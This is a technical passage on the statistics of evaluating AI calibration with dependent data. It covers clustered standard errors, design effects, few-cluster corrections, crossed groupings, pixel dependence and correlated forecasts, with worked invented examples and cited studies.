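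The bootstrap should match how the evaluator collected the data. If a model grades the answers and the evaluator corrects for its errors using a human-graded sample, the bootstrap should redraw that sample too, as Fiedler does. But it need not redraw the answers within each redrawn question, because the question's average already includes the chance variation of its ten answers, and redrawing them counts that variation twice. In the invented bin, this would overstate the variance by about 6%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-stage procedure like this, redrawing groups and then the cases within them.

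Binned ECE is biased upward, dependence makes the bias larger, and no form of redrawing removes it. If 2,000 rows consist of ten answers to each of 200 questions, ρ is 0.6, and each question's answers all fall in the same one of ten bins, the effective sample size is about 312. A calibrated system's expected binned ECE is then 0.057, compared with 0.023 for independent rows. The bootstrap adds the noise of redrawing to the noise already in the record, so the redrawn values would average about 0.08. Intervals for calibration error near zero also fail, for the same reasons as with independent rows.

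Simulating every outcome independently also makes consistency bars too narrow. The evaluator can instead draw a separate success rate for each simulated question from a beta distribution with parameters p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, and then draw that question's ten answers at that rate. Zhang and Martinez use the same model for repeated judgments. The average success rate is still p, so the simulated system is calibrated, and two answers to the same question have correlation ρ. For the invented bin, independent draws give a 95% consistency bar from about 0.81 to 0.88, which excludes the observed 0.78. With ρ = 0.6, the bar runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93 and includes it.

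### Pairs of answers from different questions

Repeated answers also bias the debiased estimator of squared calibration error, because the estimator multiplies residuals from pairs of rows that Sun and colleagues assume are independent. If μ is the true mean residual, the expected product is μ² for two rows from different questions but μ² + ρv for two rows from the same question.

In the invented bin, each row has 399 possible partners, and nine of them are answers to the same question. The estimator is therefore too high by

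(9/399) × 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.0023

on average. If the true error were zero, the evaluator would see an apparent error of about 0.05 after taking the square root. The bias grows as the bin holds fewer questions, because more of the pairs then come from the same question:

| Questions in the bin, ten answers each | Added to the squared error | Apparent error if the true error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0023 | 0.05 |
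| 20 | 0.0047 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.0238 | 0.15 |

Repeated answers can bias Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE measure even more, because it multiplies the residuals of neighbouring rows. If the system states the same probability for all ten answers to a question, and a different probability for each question, nine out of ten neighbouring pairs come from the same question. The bias is then about 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.09, and its square root gives an apparent error of 0.30.

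The remedy is to use only pairs from different questions. With K answers per question and N rows in the bin,

cross-question estimate = [(sum of all residuals)² − Σ over questions of (sum of the question's residuals)²] / [N(N − K)]

For the invented bin, the residuals add up to −28, and the squares of the 40 per-question sums add up to 460. The estimate is (784 − 460)/(400 × 390) = 0.0021, which gives a calibration error of 0.046. The ordinary debiased estimate is 0.0045, which gives an error of 0.067.

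The uncertainty changes even more than the estimate. If the true mean residual were zero and the rows were independent, the debiased estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.0006, so an estimate of 0.0045 would be overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. With ρ = 0.6, the cross-question estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0039, so a calibrated system could easily produce an estimate of 0.0021.

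Statisticians, economists and neuroscientists have studied problems other than calibration that involve the same algebra. Tsyawo (2026), in *Limit Theory for U-Statistics under Clustered and Weakly Dependent Data*, analyses averages over pairs in general and treats same-cluster pairs as a separate error term. That term is on the order of the largest cluster divided by the number of rows, here 10/400, in line with the 9/399 above. In economics, Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten's *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) removes a similar bias by leaving out each observation's whole cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference for Quadratic Forms* (2026) describes the resulting estimator as unbiased by construction. Neuroscientists face the same problem when measuring how differently the brain responds to two stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends multiplying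 differences from independent runs, so that noise doesn't inflate the squared distance.

For any other method that requires independent rows, the evaluator can keep one randomly chosen answer per question. This reduces the effective sample size in the invented bin from 62 to 40, a modest loss. The evaluator can also repeat this selection many times and average the debiased estimates. If every question has the same number of answers, that average approaches the cross-question estimate, because each selection contains only pairs from different questions.

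If a method fits a recalibration curve on one half of the data and tests it on the other, all the answers to a question must go into the same half. Otherwise the curve can fit the difficulty of particular questions that also appear in the test half, and the test will overstate how much recalibration would help on new questions.

### More questions or more answers

With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the mean residual is

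v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] / n

More answers per question reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more questions reduce the whole expression. At ρ = 0.6, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the variance by 36%. Doubling the number of questions, with one answer each, cuts it by 50% and requires a fifth as many answers. Ten answers to each of the 40 questions in the bin give an effective sample size of 62, and unlimited answers would raise it only to 40/0.6, or about 67.

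If questions were free and only answers cost money, the evaluator should always ask each question once. In practice, someone has to write each question and establish its correct answer. Let a new question cost C times as much as one answer. The total cost is then proportional to n(C + K), and the variance for a given budget is lowest at

K = √( C · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

| Cost of a question relative to one answer | Best K at ρ = 0.3 | Best K at ρ = 0.6 |
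|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 11 | 6 |
| 150 | 19 | 10 |

At ρ = 0.6, ten answers per question are worthwhile only if a question costs about 150 times as much as an answer. Questions written by experts may cost that much, but questions from an existing benchmark are unlikely to.

Ning and colleagues tested the trade-off directly. They compared two ways of planning web searches and spent about 34 million tokens on each of three designs:

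| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per search attempt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the design with five answers per question. But at the recorded fees, which included discounts for repeated text, the designs with 446 and 174 questions gave about the same precision per dollar, with wide uncertainty. The outcome was a difference in answer quality rather than a residual, but the same variance formula applies.

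The best K depends on ρ, and a pilot study with two answers per question may estimate ρ badly. When Ning and colleagues increased the search attempts on 48 questions from two to five, the share of variance they attributed to differences between questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%. A pilot with five or more answers per question would be safer.

Repeated answers help more when the evaluator compares two systems on the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels in the difference. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from variation between answers. That corresponds to a ρ of at most 0.2 for the differences. When ρ is 0.2, ten answers per question cut the variance by 72%. Wang measured correctness, so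 an evaluator comparing calibration should check whether residuals behave the same way.

Repeats also matter more for a claim about a fixed set of questions than for a claim about new ones. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and repeat 220 tasks chosen at random. If the repeated runs rarely disagree, the skipped runs would probably have changed the score little, so the interval can be narrower. It was narrower on average than with uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 tests, with a median reduction of 30.6%. With only one run per task, the evaluator could not tell how much the skipped runs would have differed. For a claim about new questions, the evaluator can compute a valid standard error without repeats, because the spread of single answers across questions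 already reflects variation both between questions and between runs.

### How many questions to ask

An evaluator can work out in advance how many questions are needed to detect a gap of a given size. Miller gives the formula for comparing two models. The version for one system's mean residual, with a test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap), is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] / (gap)²

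With v = 0.16 and ρ = 0.6, it gives:

| True gap | Questions asked once | Questions asked ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 130 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 320 |
| 0.02 | 3,100 | 2,000 |

For a single bin, the evaluator needs 500 answers to detect a gap of 0.05 if every question is new, but 3,200 if each question gets ten answers. The same factor applies to equivalence tests. A tolerance of 0.05 requires 550 independent rows, so the evaluator needs 550 questions asked once or about 350 asked ten times.

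In the invented bin, asking 40 questions ten times each gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 0.15 or larger. Asking each question a thousand times would lower that minimum gap only to 0.14.

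## Few groups and several layers of grouping

Questions about the same document can share errors, just as repeated answers to one question do. If the system misreads a table, it may miss every question that depends on it. In the invented evaluation, the bin's 40 questions come from only eight documents, with five questions about each:

| Document | Right answers out of 50 | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
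| A | 50 | +0.15 |
| B | 48 | +0.11 |
| C | 46 | +0.07 |
| D | 42 | −0.01 |
| E | 40 | −0.05 |
| F | 37 | −0.11 |
| G | 25 | −0.35 |
| H | 24 | −0.37 |

The mean residual is still −0.07, but it depends heavily on documents G and H. Without them it would be +0.03.

The average residuals of two questions about the same document have a correlation of about 0.2. With five questions per document, this gives a further design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the standard error rises from 0.052 to 0.052 × √1.8 = 0.070. Treating the eight document averages as the data gives the same standard error, since their standard deviation is 0.198 and 0.198/√8 = 0.070.

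| Unit treated as independent | Number | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 400 | 0.021 | 1.96 | −0.07 ± 0.04 |
| Question | 40 | 0.052 | 1.96 | −0.07 ± 0.10 |
| Document | 8 | 0.070 | 2.36 | −0.07 ± 0.17 |

The interval now runs from −0.24 to +0.10, so the bin provides almost no evidence of overconfidence on new documents. The interval is wider partly because having only eight documents requires a larger multiplier.

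### Corrections for few clusters

The clustered standard error formula used for questions gives 0.065 instead of 0.070 when applied to documents. This is too low because the formula uses each document's distance from the observed mean, which is calculated from the same documents. With G clusters of equal size, multiplying by √(G/(G − 1)) corrects this. The cluster bootstrap has the same flaw, and resampling the eight documents also gives a standard error of 0.065.

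Even the corrected standard error is an estimate from eight numbers, and it will typically be off by about a quarter. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. If the cluster averages follow a normal distribution, the effect is:

| Clusters | Coverage of a "95%" interval with neither correction | Multiplier from the t distribution |
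|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 3.18 |
| 8 | 89% | 2.36 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.02 |

False alarms can be more frequent with real clusters than in the table, because real clusters differ in size and their averages may be skewed. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a guide by the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that recommends about 50 clusters. The paper adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. The rate would be 7% to 9% under the table's ideal conditions.

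A sign-flipping test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It assumes that for a calibrated system, each document's mean residual is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. Eight documents then have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. In the invented bin, 96 of these patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as −0.07, for a p-value of 0.38, compared with 0.35 from the t distribution. With five documents there would be only 32 patterns, and the smallest possible p-value would be 2/32 = 0.06, so the test could never reject calibration at the 5% level. The symmetry assumption is also doubtful at high stated probabilities. At 0.85, a document's mean residual can range from −0.85 to +0.15.

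None of these corrections adds information. Unlimited questions about the same eight documents would narrow the interval only to about ±0.12. Keeping the total at 40 questions but asking each about a different document would narrow it to ±0.11, so an evaluator who can choose should use more documents and write fewer questions about each.

### Two views of clustered standard errors

Miller argues for clustered standard errors using reading tests, which ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was 1.10. If we ignore differences in passage size, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.1 between scores on the same passage. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies, and the clustered formula adapts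 to both. Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters along with the number of questions.

A more critical view comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors in large samples.) They simulated clustered questions as follows:

1. Draw the system's overall accuracy, θ, evenly between 0 and 1.
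2. Draw a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A small d makes the clusters differ more.
3. For each cluster, draw an accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), whose mean is θ.
4. Mark each answer in the cluster right with that probability.

The within-cluster correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of θ and generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained θ.

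With few questions, both ordinary and clustered intervals contained θ less often than they should. One reason is that the standard error is zero when a system gets every question right or every question wrong, so the interval shrinks to a point. Even with 100 unclustered questions, nominal 95% intervals contained θ only 92.5% of the time. Of the methods tested on clustered questions, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

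The Bayesian method starts with 10,000 pairs of θ and d drawn from the distributions in steps 1 and 2. It weights each pair by the probability, given that pair, of the observed number of right answers in every cluster. It then redraws values of θ in proportion to these weights and reports the middle 95%. The calculation takes well under a second.

This comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from exactly the distributions it assumes, so its average coverage is correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with θ concentrated near 0.5, near 0.83 or near 0.17, and with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Coverage stayed close to the target. But in these checks the distribution of d still matched the method's assumption. With few clusters, the data provide little information about d, so a wrong assumption about its distribution could do more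 damage.

The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both reject treating grouped questions as independent, and Bowyer and colleagues accept methods based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Miller's examples have at least 250 clusters, so a correction for few clusters would change almost nothing. The formula is weak in cases like the invented bin. Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals based on the t distribution, but only for comparing two models on unclustered questions. Coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 1 wide and therefore useless. The interval for eight documents, at ±0.17, is wide but still rules out severe overconfidence.

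### A hierarchical model for residuals

Bowyer and colleagues model accuracy, but an evaluator can build a similar model for residuals. In the simplest version, each document's average residual varies around the system's true mean residual, μ, with standard deviation s, which includes both real differences between documents and chance variation in the questions and answers. The model is hierarchical because it treats the documents as draws from a population and estimates the population's mean and spread together.

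A Bayesian version needs a prior distribution for μ and one for s. With standard priors that favour no particular values, the 95% interval for μ is the same ±0.17 that the t distribution gives. An informative prior for s can narrow or widen it. Suppose earlier evaluations suggest a value for s, and the evaluator gives that value as much weight as 20 degrees of freedom:

| Value of s suggested by earlier evaluations | 95% interval |
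|---|---|
| None | −0.07 ± 0.17 |
| 0.1 | −0.07 ± 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.07 ± 0.14 |
| 0.3 | −0.07 ± 0.20 |

The observed spread of the eight documents is 0.198. A prior consistent with this value narrows the interval by making s less uncertain. A prior of 0.1 narrows the interval much more, but only by overriding the data, so an evaluator who uses such a prior should also report the result without it.

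The best source for the prior may be the rest of the same evaluation. If documents differ about as much in the other bins as in this one, a hierarchical model fitted to all 200 questions can estimate the spread between documents from all 40 in the record instead of the eight in this bin. This assumption needs checking, because residuals vary less when stated probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

When the stated probabilities vary, an evaluator can use a standard logistic model, which adds an overall shift, a document effect and a question effect to the log-odds of the stated probability. An overall shift of zero in this model doesn't mean the system is calibrated. If the stated probability is 0.85 and the combined effects have a standard deviation of 3 on the log-odds scale, a shift of zero implies an average success rate of only about 0.70. The evaluator has to average the success rates over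 the document and question effects before comparing the result with the stated probability. A beta distribution like the one in step 3, with its mean set to the stated probability, avoids this problem.

### Nested and crossed groups

In the invented evaluation, the groups are nested, with each answer belonging to one question and each question to one document. The evaluator needs to cluster only by document, the highest level, because a document's average already includes the variation among its questions and answers.

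Two groupings are crossed when each group in one overlaps with many groups in the other. If an evaluator asks every question with each of five prompt templates, a row shares its document with some rows and its template with others. Clustering by document doesn't account for the dependence between rows that share a template. A template that makes the system sound more confident shifts the residuals for all documents, and adding documents doesn't average that shift out.

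Suppose the mean residual varies across prompt templates with a standard deviation of 0.04. A claim about reasonable prompts in general has to allow for this variation, unlike a claim about one fixed prompt, as in the invented evaluation. For the general claim, an evaluation with a single template would have a standard error of √(0.070² + 0.04²) = 0.081, and even with unlimited documents it would be 0.04. Data from a single template also can't show how much templates differ, so the evaluator would have to get the 0.04 from somewhere else. The same problems arise when a single judge model grades every answer.

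For two crossed groups, a standard estimate of the variance is

variance clustered by document + variance clustered by template − variance clustered by document-template pair

The subtraction is necessary because rows that share both a document and a template are counted twice, once in each of the first two terms. The estimate still needs enough documents and enough templates. Five templates provide only four degrees of freedom, however many documents there are.

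*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shows how a bootstrap can miss one of two crossed groupings. The study tested whether agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness. Each of 53 students on a graduate course took some test questions and sampled 50 answers per question from each of two models or prompts. The students wrote their own prompts, and their questions overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students tested each combination of question and condition. The bootstrap resampled students and then questions within each student's set, so it did not account for the dependence between different students' results on the same question.

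That scheme treats the questions as nested within students. If a difficult question appears in three students' sets, the bootstrap redraws it as three unrelated questions, so it leaves out the dependence between students who tested the same question. The paper notes this limitation and reports a second bootstrap that redraws questions instead of students. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.33 from the first bootstrap and 0.09 to 0.32 from the second.

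Neither interval covers both sources of variation. A cautious evaluator could add the two variances without subtracting the overlap, which gives an interval for the correlation of roughly 0.03 to 0.37, still above zero but only just. A fully crossed bootstrap would resample students and questions independently and weight each row by the number of times its student was drawn multiplied by the number of times its question was drawn.

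The study also divided the students among three comparisons, so each comparison has only 17 or 18 students. They all took the same course and may have shared code, which makes the course a cluster. With only one course, nobody can estimate how much courses differ.

### Variation between task designs

Prompt templates are one part of task design, which also includes the number of items per prompt and whether the model must state its confidence. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. Seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs combined three ways of ordering or separating the two questions, one or six tweets per prompt, and the presence or absence of a request for confidence. Each model ran each design three times, which produced 755,999 usable labels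 for each question.

They then split the variation in the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets into its sources. Models and designs are crossed here, so the task-design component includes the extent to which one design affects different models differently. Standard deviations are in percentage points, and each design effect includes all the sources above it:

| Source | Offensive language: standard deviation | Design effect so far | Hate speech: standard deviation | Design effect so far |
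|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

With all four sources included, the 3,000 tweets are equivalent to about 39 independent ones for offensive language and 27 for hate speech. Repeating the same design would have revealed almost none of this reduction, because repeated runs contribute so little to it.

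These figures describe the share of tweets given a label, not calibration error. The last row applies only to a claim about language models in general, since an evaluator testing one model has no reason to count differences between models as error. The design effects also depend on the number of tweets. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, sampling variance would be ten times larger and the design effect for offensive language would be about 9, although the task designs would differ just as much. The variation between models is estimated from seven models. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation, estimated at 3.25, would run from roughly 2 to 7.

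Task design also affects stated confidence directly. When Reiter and colleagues put six tweets in a prompt instead of one, average confidence in the offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 percentage points. If accuracy stayed the same, that drop would raise the mean residual by 0.066, almost enough to cancel the gap in the invented bin. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labeled hateful by 1.0.

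An evaluator who wants a claim to cover several task designs therefore has to test several. A design's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another. For example, putting six tweets in a prompt raised the share marked hateful for three models and lowered it for four.

### A guarantee for dependent pixels

Image segmentation has very large clusters. A segmentation model states, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to an object such as a tumour, and neighbouring pixels usually have the same label. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, replace each pixel's stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Their guarantee, which allows for the dependence between pixels, limits the chance that the new probability is more than ε from the true frequency.

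The limit depends on how much each pixel's label reveals about the others. The method puts the pixels in order and measures how much changing one label would change the probability of each later label, given the labels before it. Let Rᵢ be the sum of these influences for pixel i, counting 1 for the pixel itself, and let qᵢ be the largest possible variance of its label once the earlier labels are known. For n pixels in a bin and a small ε, the chance of a larger error is at most about

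2 · exp(−ε² / (2S)), where S = (1/n²) · Σ qᵢRᵢ²

For independent pixels every Rᵢ is 1. Because R is squared, strong dependence can greatly increase the number of pixels required, but a smaller q can offset part of the increase. Suppose half the pixels in a line are in the object, and each pixel has the same label as the one before it 95% of the time. The influences are then 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and R is 10. But the next label is largely predictable from the previous one, so q is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 instead of 0.25. The required number of pixels rises by a factor of 100 × 0.0475/0.25 = 19, which is exactly the design effect for this pattern. If some combination of earlier labels could leave the next one with a 50% chance of being either label, q would be 0.25 and the factor would be 100. For an ε of 0.05 at 95% confidence, one bin would need about 800 pixels if they were independent, 15,000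 if q were 0.0475 and 74,000 if q were 0.25. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, spread over all the bins.

The guarantee assumes that the images are independent. It also assumes that once a pixel's new probability is known, the probabilities of other pixels give no further information about its label, and that pixels with the same probability have the same true frequency wherever they are in the image. Viti and Holler acknowledge that the second assumption may be too strong. They also must estimate the influences by fitting a model to the labels, so in practice the guarantee is approximate. In tests on nine sets of images, the results were consistent with the estimated limit, whereas a limit that treated pixels as independent was too optimistic.

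Treating each pixel as a data point works because pixels influence each other less the farther apart they are, so a large image contains many nearly independent regions. Viti and Holler fit a curve that falls to zero as distance grows, so it would miss a fault that affects a whole image, such as poor lighting. There is no comparable distance between questions about one document. If a misreading affects all of them equally, R grows with every question the evaluator adds, and only more documents can make the estimate precise.

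## Forecasts whose outcomes share a cause

Questions about one document form an obvious cluster, because the evaluator chose the document. Forecasts of real events are harder to group. One recession can determine the outcomes of forecasts about a retailer, an airline and an election, even though nothing in the dataset links them.

### A hundred correct forecasts

Suppose a system forecasts whether each of 100 companies will fail in the coming year, and states 5% every time. There is a 10% chance of a financial crisis. In a crisis each company fails with probability 0.41, and otherwise with probability 0.01. Once it is known whether there is a crisis, the failures are independent. Each company's overall chance of failure is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05, so 5% is the correct forecast for anyone who can't foresee whether there will be a crisis.

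The observed failure rate will still almost never be close to 5%. It will usually be near 1%, and about one year in ten it will be near 41%. Its variance has one part from the crisis and another from chance among the companies:

0.1 × 0.9 × (0.41 − 0.01)² + 0.0331/100 = 0.0144 + 0.0003 = 0.0147

Here 0.0331 is the average variance of a single outcome once we know whether there was a crisis.

| | Independent failures | Shared crisis |
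|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ between two residuals | 0 | 0.30 |
| Design effect | 1 | 31 |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation of the failure rate | 0.022 | 0.12 |

An evaluator who assumes independence might reject calibration if at most one company fails or at least ten do. If failures are independent, this rule rejects correct forecasts 6.5% of the time. With the possible crisis, it rejects them 76% of the time, usually because they look too high and occasionally because they look far too low. More companies wouldn't help, because even a million would have an effective sample size of only 3.3.

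In the extreme case, one uncertain number determines every outcome. Let X be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a forecaster state 0.30 for "X is below 0.30", 0.31 for "X is below 0.31", and so on. All of these probabilities are correct. But if X turns out to be 0.37, the propositions with stated probabilities above 0.37 are true and the rest are false, so propositions with nearly the same stated probability almost always have the same outcome. With narrow bins, the binned ECE is therefore X²/2 + (1 − X)²/2, which is never below 0.25 and averages 0.33, however many propositions there are. The forecasting platform Metaculus has used a mild version of this design, turning one question about US GDP into separate questions about whether it will exceed 2% and 4%.

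### When the record hides the correlation

In a year without a crisis, the data contain no sign of the problem, because the companies fail independently at a rate of 1%, just as they would if no crisis were possible.

A longer record may not help. The chance of ten years without a crisis is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The record would then hold 1,000 forecasts and about 10 failures instead of 50, for a mean residual of −0.04. (Since p is now the chance of an event, a negative residual means that the forecasts look too high.)

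| Source of the standard error | Standard error | Gap of −0.04 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rows treated as independent | 0.007 | 5.8 |
| Clustering by year | 0.003 | 13 |
| True variation over ten-year records | 0.038 | 1.0 |

Clustering by year is the right approach, but here it makes the error bar even narrower, because it estimates the variation between years from the record, and ten quiet years hardly differ. In this example, a nominal 95% interval from ten years of data contains the true value only about 65% of the time. The evaluator would need 29 years of data for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crisis. Until the record includes a crisis, any allowance for one has to come from other evidence, such as the history of earlier crises.

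The evaluator can learn more from a record with no crisis by asking the system for the probability of a crisis and for each company's probability of failure with and without one. In this example, those probabilities are 10%, 41% and 1%. One year without a crisis then provides 100 independent tests of the 1% forecast, one test of the 10% forecast, and none of the 41% forecast.

### Grouping forecasts by event

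If the system gave no such conditional forecasts, the evaluator can group the forecasts by the event that could settle them together. All forecasts that depend on one election form a cluster, whatever their topics or stated probabilities. The evaluator can then use the same clustered standard errors as for repeated answers. It's best to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because afterwards it's easy to find a common cause for almost any set of surprises. When one forecast depends on two events, merging their clusters is the cautious choice. If a single shock could affect nearly every forecast, the whole period is one cluster.

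Some groupings require no judgement. If an event happens within 30 days, it has also happened within 90, so forecasts of one event with several deadlines belong together. Let a be the chance that it happens by the earlier deadline and b the chance that it happens by the later one. If the forecasts are correct, the correlation between their residuals is

ρ = √( a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) )

With chances of 10% and 20%, ρ is 0.67. Daily updates are an even clearer case. A system that revises one forecast every day for 60 days produces 60 rows with a single outcome. The evaluator should treat them as one cluster, and should usually average the residuals within each question first so that long-running questions don't dominate the result. (A system that learns each outcome before making its next forecast raises a different problem.)

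Distant deadlines can also bias a backtest, in which a system with knowledge only up to some past date forecasts events whose outcomes are now known. A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could enter a set of questions settled by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had settled early in this way. Correct probabilities for such questions look too low because all of them resolved yes. They propose keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the evaluation.

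Mutually exclusive outcomes can instead make forecasts look better calibrated than they should. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% will always look perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the others. If a front-runner wins, the 10% group has a success rate of 20%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated, even though their forecasts are more useful and have a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

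Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalise useful forecasting, but much of the penalty in this example comes from having only one conclave. The five front-runners include either one winner or none, so their success rate must be 20% or 0%. Over many conclaves it could average 10%, and both forecasters could be well calibrated. The better-informed one would then have the higher resolution.

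### Collecting more periods

A shared cause affects all the forecasts in a period, so the evaluator needs more periods. For the company forecasts:

| Design | Standard deviation of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 companies in one year | 0.121 |
| 1,000 companies in one year | 0.120 |
| 10 companies in each of ten years | 0.042 |
| 100 companies in each of ten years | 0.038 |

The same 100 forecasts are about three times as precise when they cover ten years instead of one.

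Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate backtesting periods, each with its own starting date. Changing only the dates on which questions settle isn't enough, because if every backtest starts in September 2024, the undecided US presidential election can affect them all. Generating more questions for the same period has limited value, because an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about the world. Separate periods are becoming harder to find because developers now train models on data from closer to the release date, which leaves a shorter stretch of past events not covered by a new model's training data.

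A single period also rewards gambling on the shared cause. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that determines whether all later flips land heads with probability 2/3 or with probability 1/3. Before anyone sees the hidden coin, the correct forecast for each flip is 1/2. The table compares that forecast with two gambles, using the expected logarithmic score per flip (closer to zero is better):

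| Forecast for every flip | Score if heads is likelier | Score if tails is likelier | Apparent calibration error in a long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | 0 or 0.33 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.17 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | 0 or 0.33 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score across the two cases, −0.69 against −0.75 for a gambler. But in any one long record, it almost certainly comes second to a gambler who also looks perfectly calibrated. A benchmark that ranks many systems over one period can therefore put a lucky gambler first. Over five independent periods, a system that always bets on heads has only a 3% chance of guessing right every time.

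Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current language models gamble like this, but people do. Their paper quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning.

### Correlation models from credit risk

Banks face the same problem when they check the default probabilities behind their credit ratings, because a downturn hits many borrowers at once. A standard tool is the one-factor model developed by Oldřich Vasicek, which also underlies the international Basel rules on bank capital. It gives each borrower i a hidden score:

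√r · Z + √(1 − r) · εᵢ

Z is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), the cut-off that makes the overall chance of default equal to p. If the economy turns out to be in state z, the chance of default becomes

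Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √r · z) / √(1 − r) )

To get a 95% range for the default rate of a very large group, the evaluator sets z to 1.96 and then to −1.96. If the stated probability of 5% is correct, the results are:

| Correlation r between scores | Correlation ρ between residuals | Effective size of 100 forecasts | 95% range for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 46 | 1.6% to 11% |
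| 0.12 | 0.03 | 24 | 0.7% to 15% |
| 0.24 | 0.07 | 12 | 0.1% to 22% |

The Basel rules set r between 0.12 and 0.24 for ordinary corporate loans. The corresponding correlations between residuals are small, but even a ρ of 0.03 reduces 100 forecasts to the equivalent of 24 independent forecasts.

Evaluators of AI forecasts have nothing comparable to the decades of defaults that banks can use to estimate r, but they can report how large r would have to be for the record to be compatible with calibration. For example, a failure rate of 12% in a very large group is compatible with correct 5% forecasts if r is about 0.07 or more. Readers can then judge whether that much correlation is plausible. The result also depends on how the model represents the shared cause. A rare, severe crisis like the invented one produces much worse years than a normally distributed factor with a modest r.

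### How AI forecasting benchmarks treat related questions

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. It draws questions from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets. Each dataset question has eight deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead. In the first comparison with people, 200 questions produced 498 scored forecasts.

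The significance tests in that paper treat questions as independent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate confidence, but they expect little harm because the questions cover many domains and sources. Their argument is only partly convincing, because questions from the same source can be closely related. One source has only questions about whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the forecast's due date. If the due date is unusually hot across France, most of the answers will be no. A fall in the stock market can also determine the answers to many of the share-price questions.

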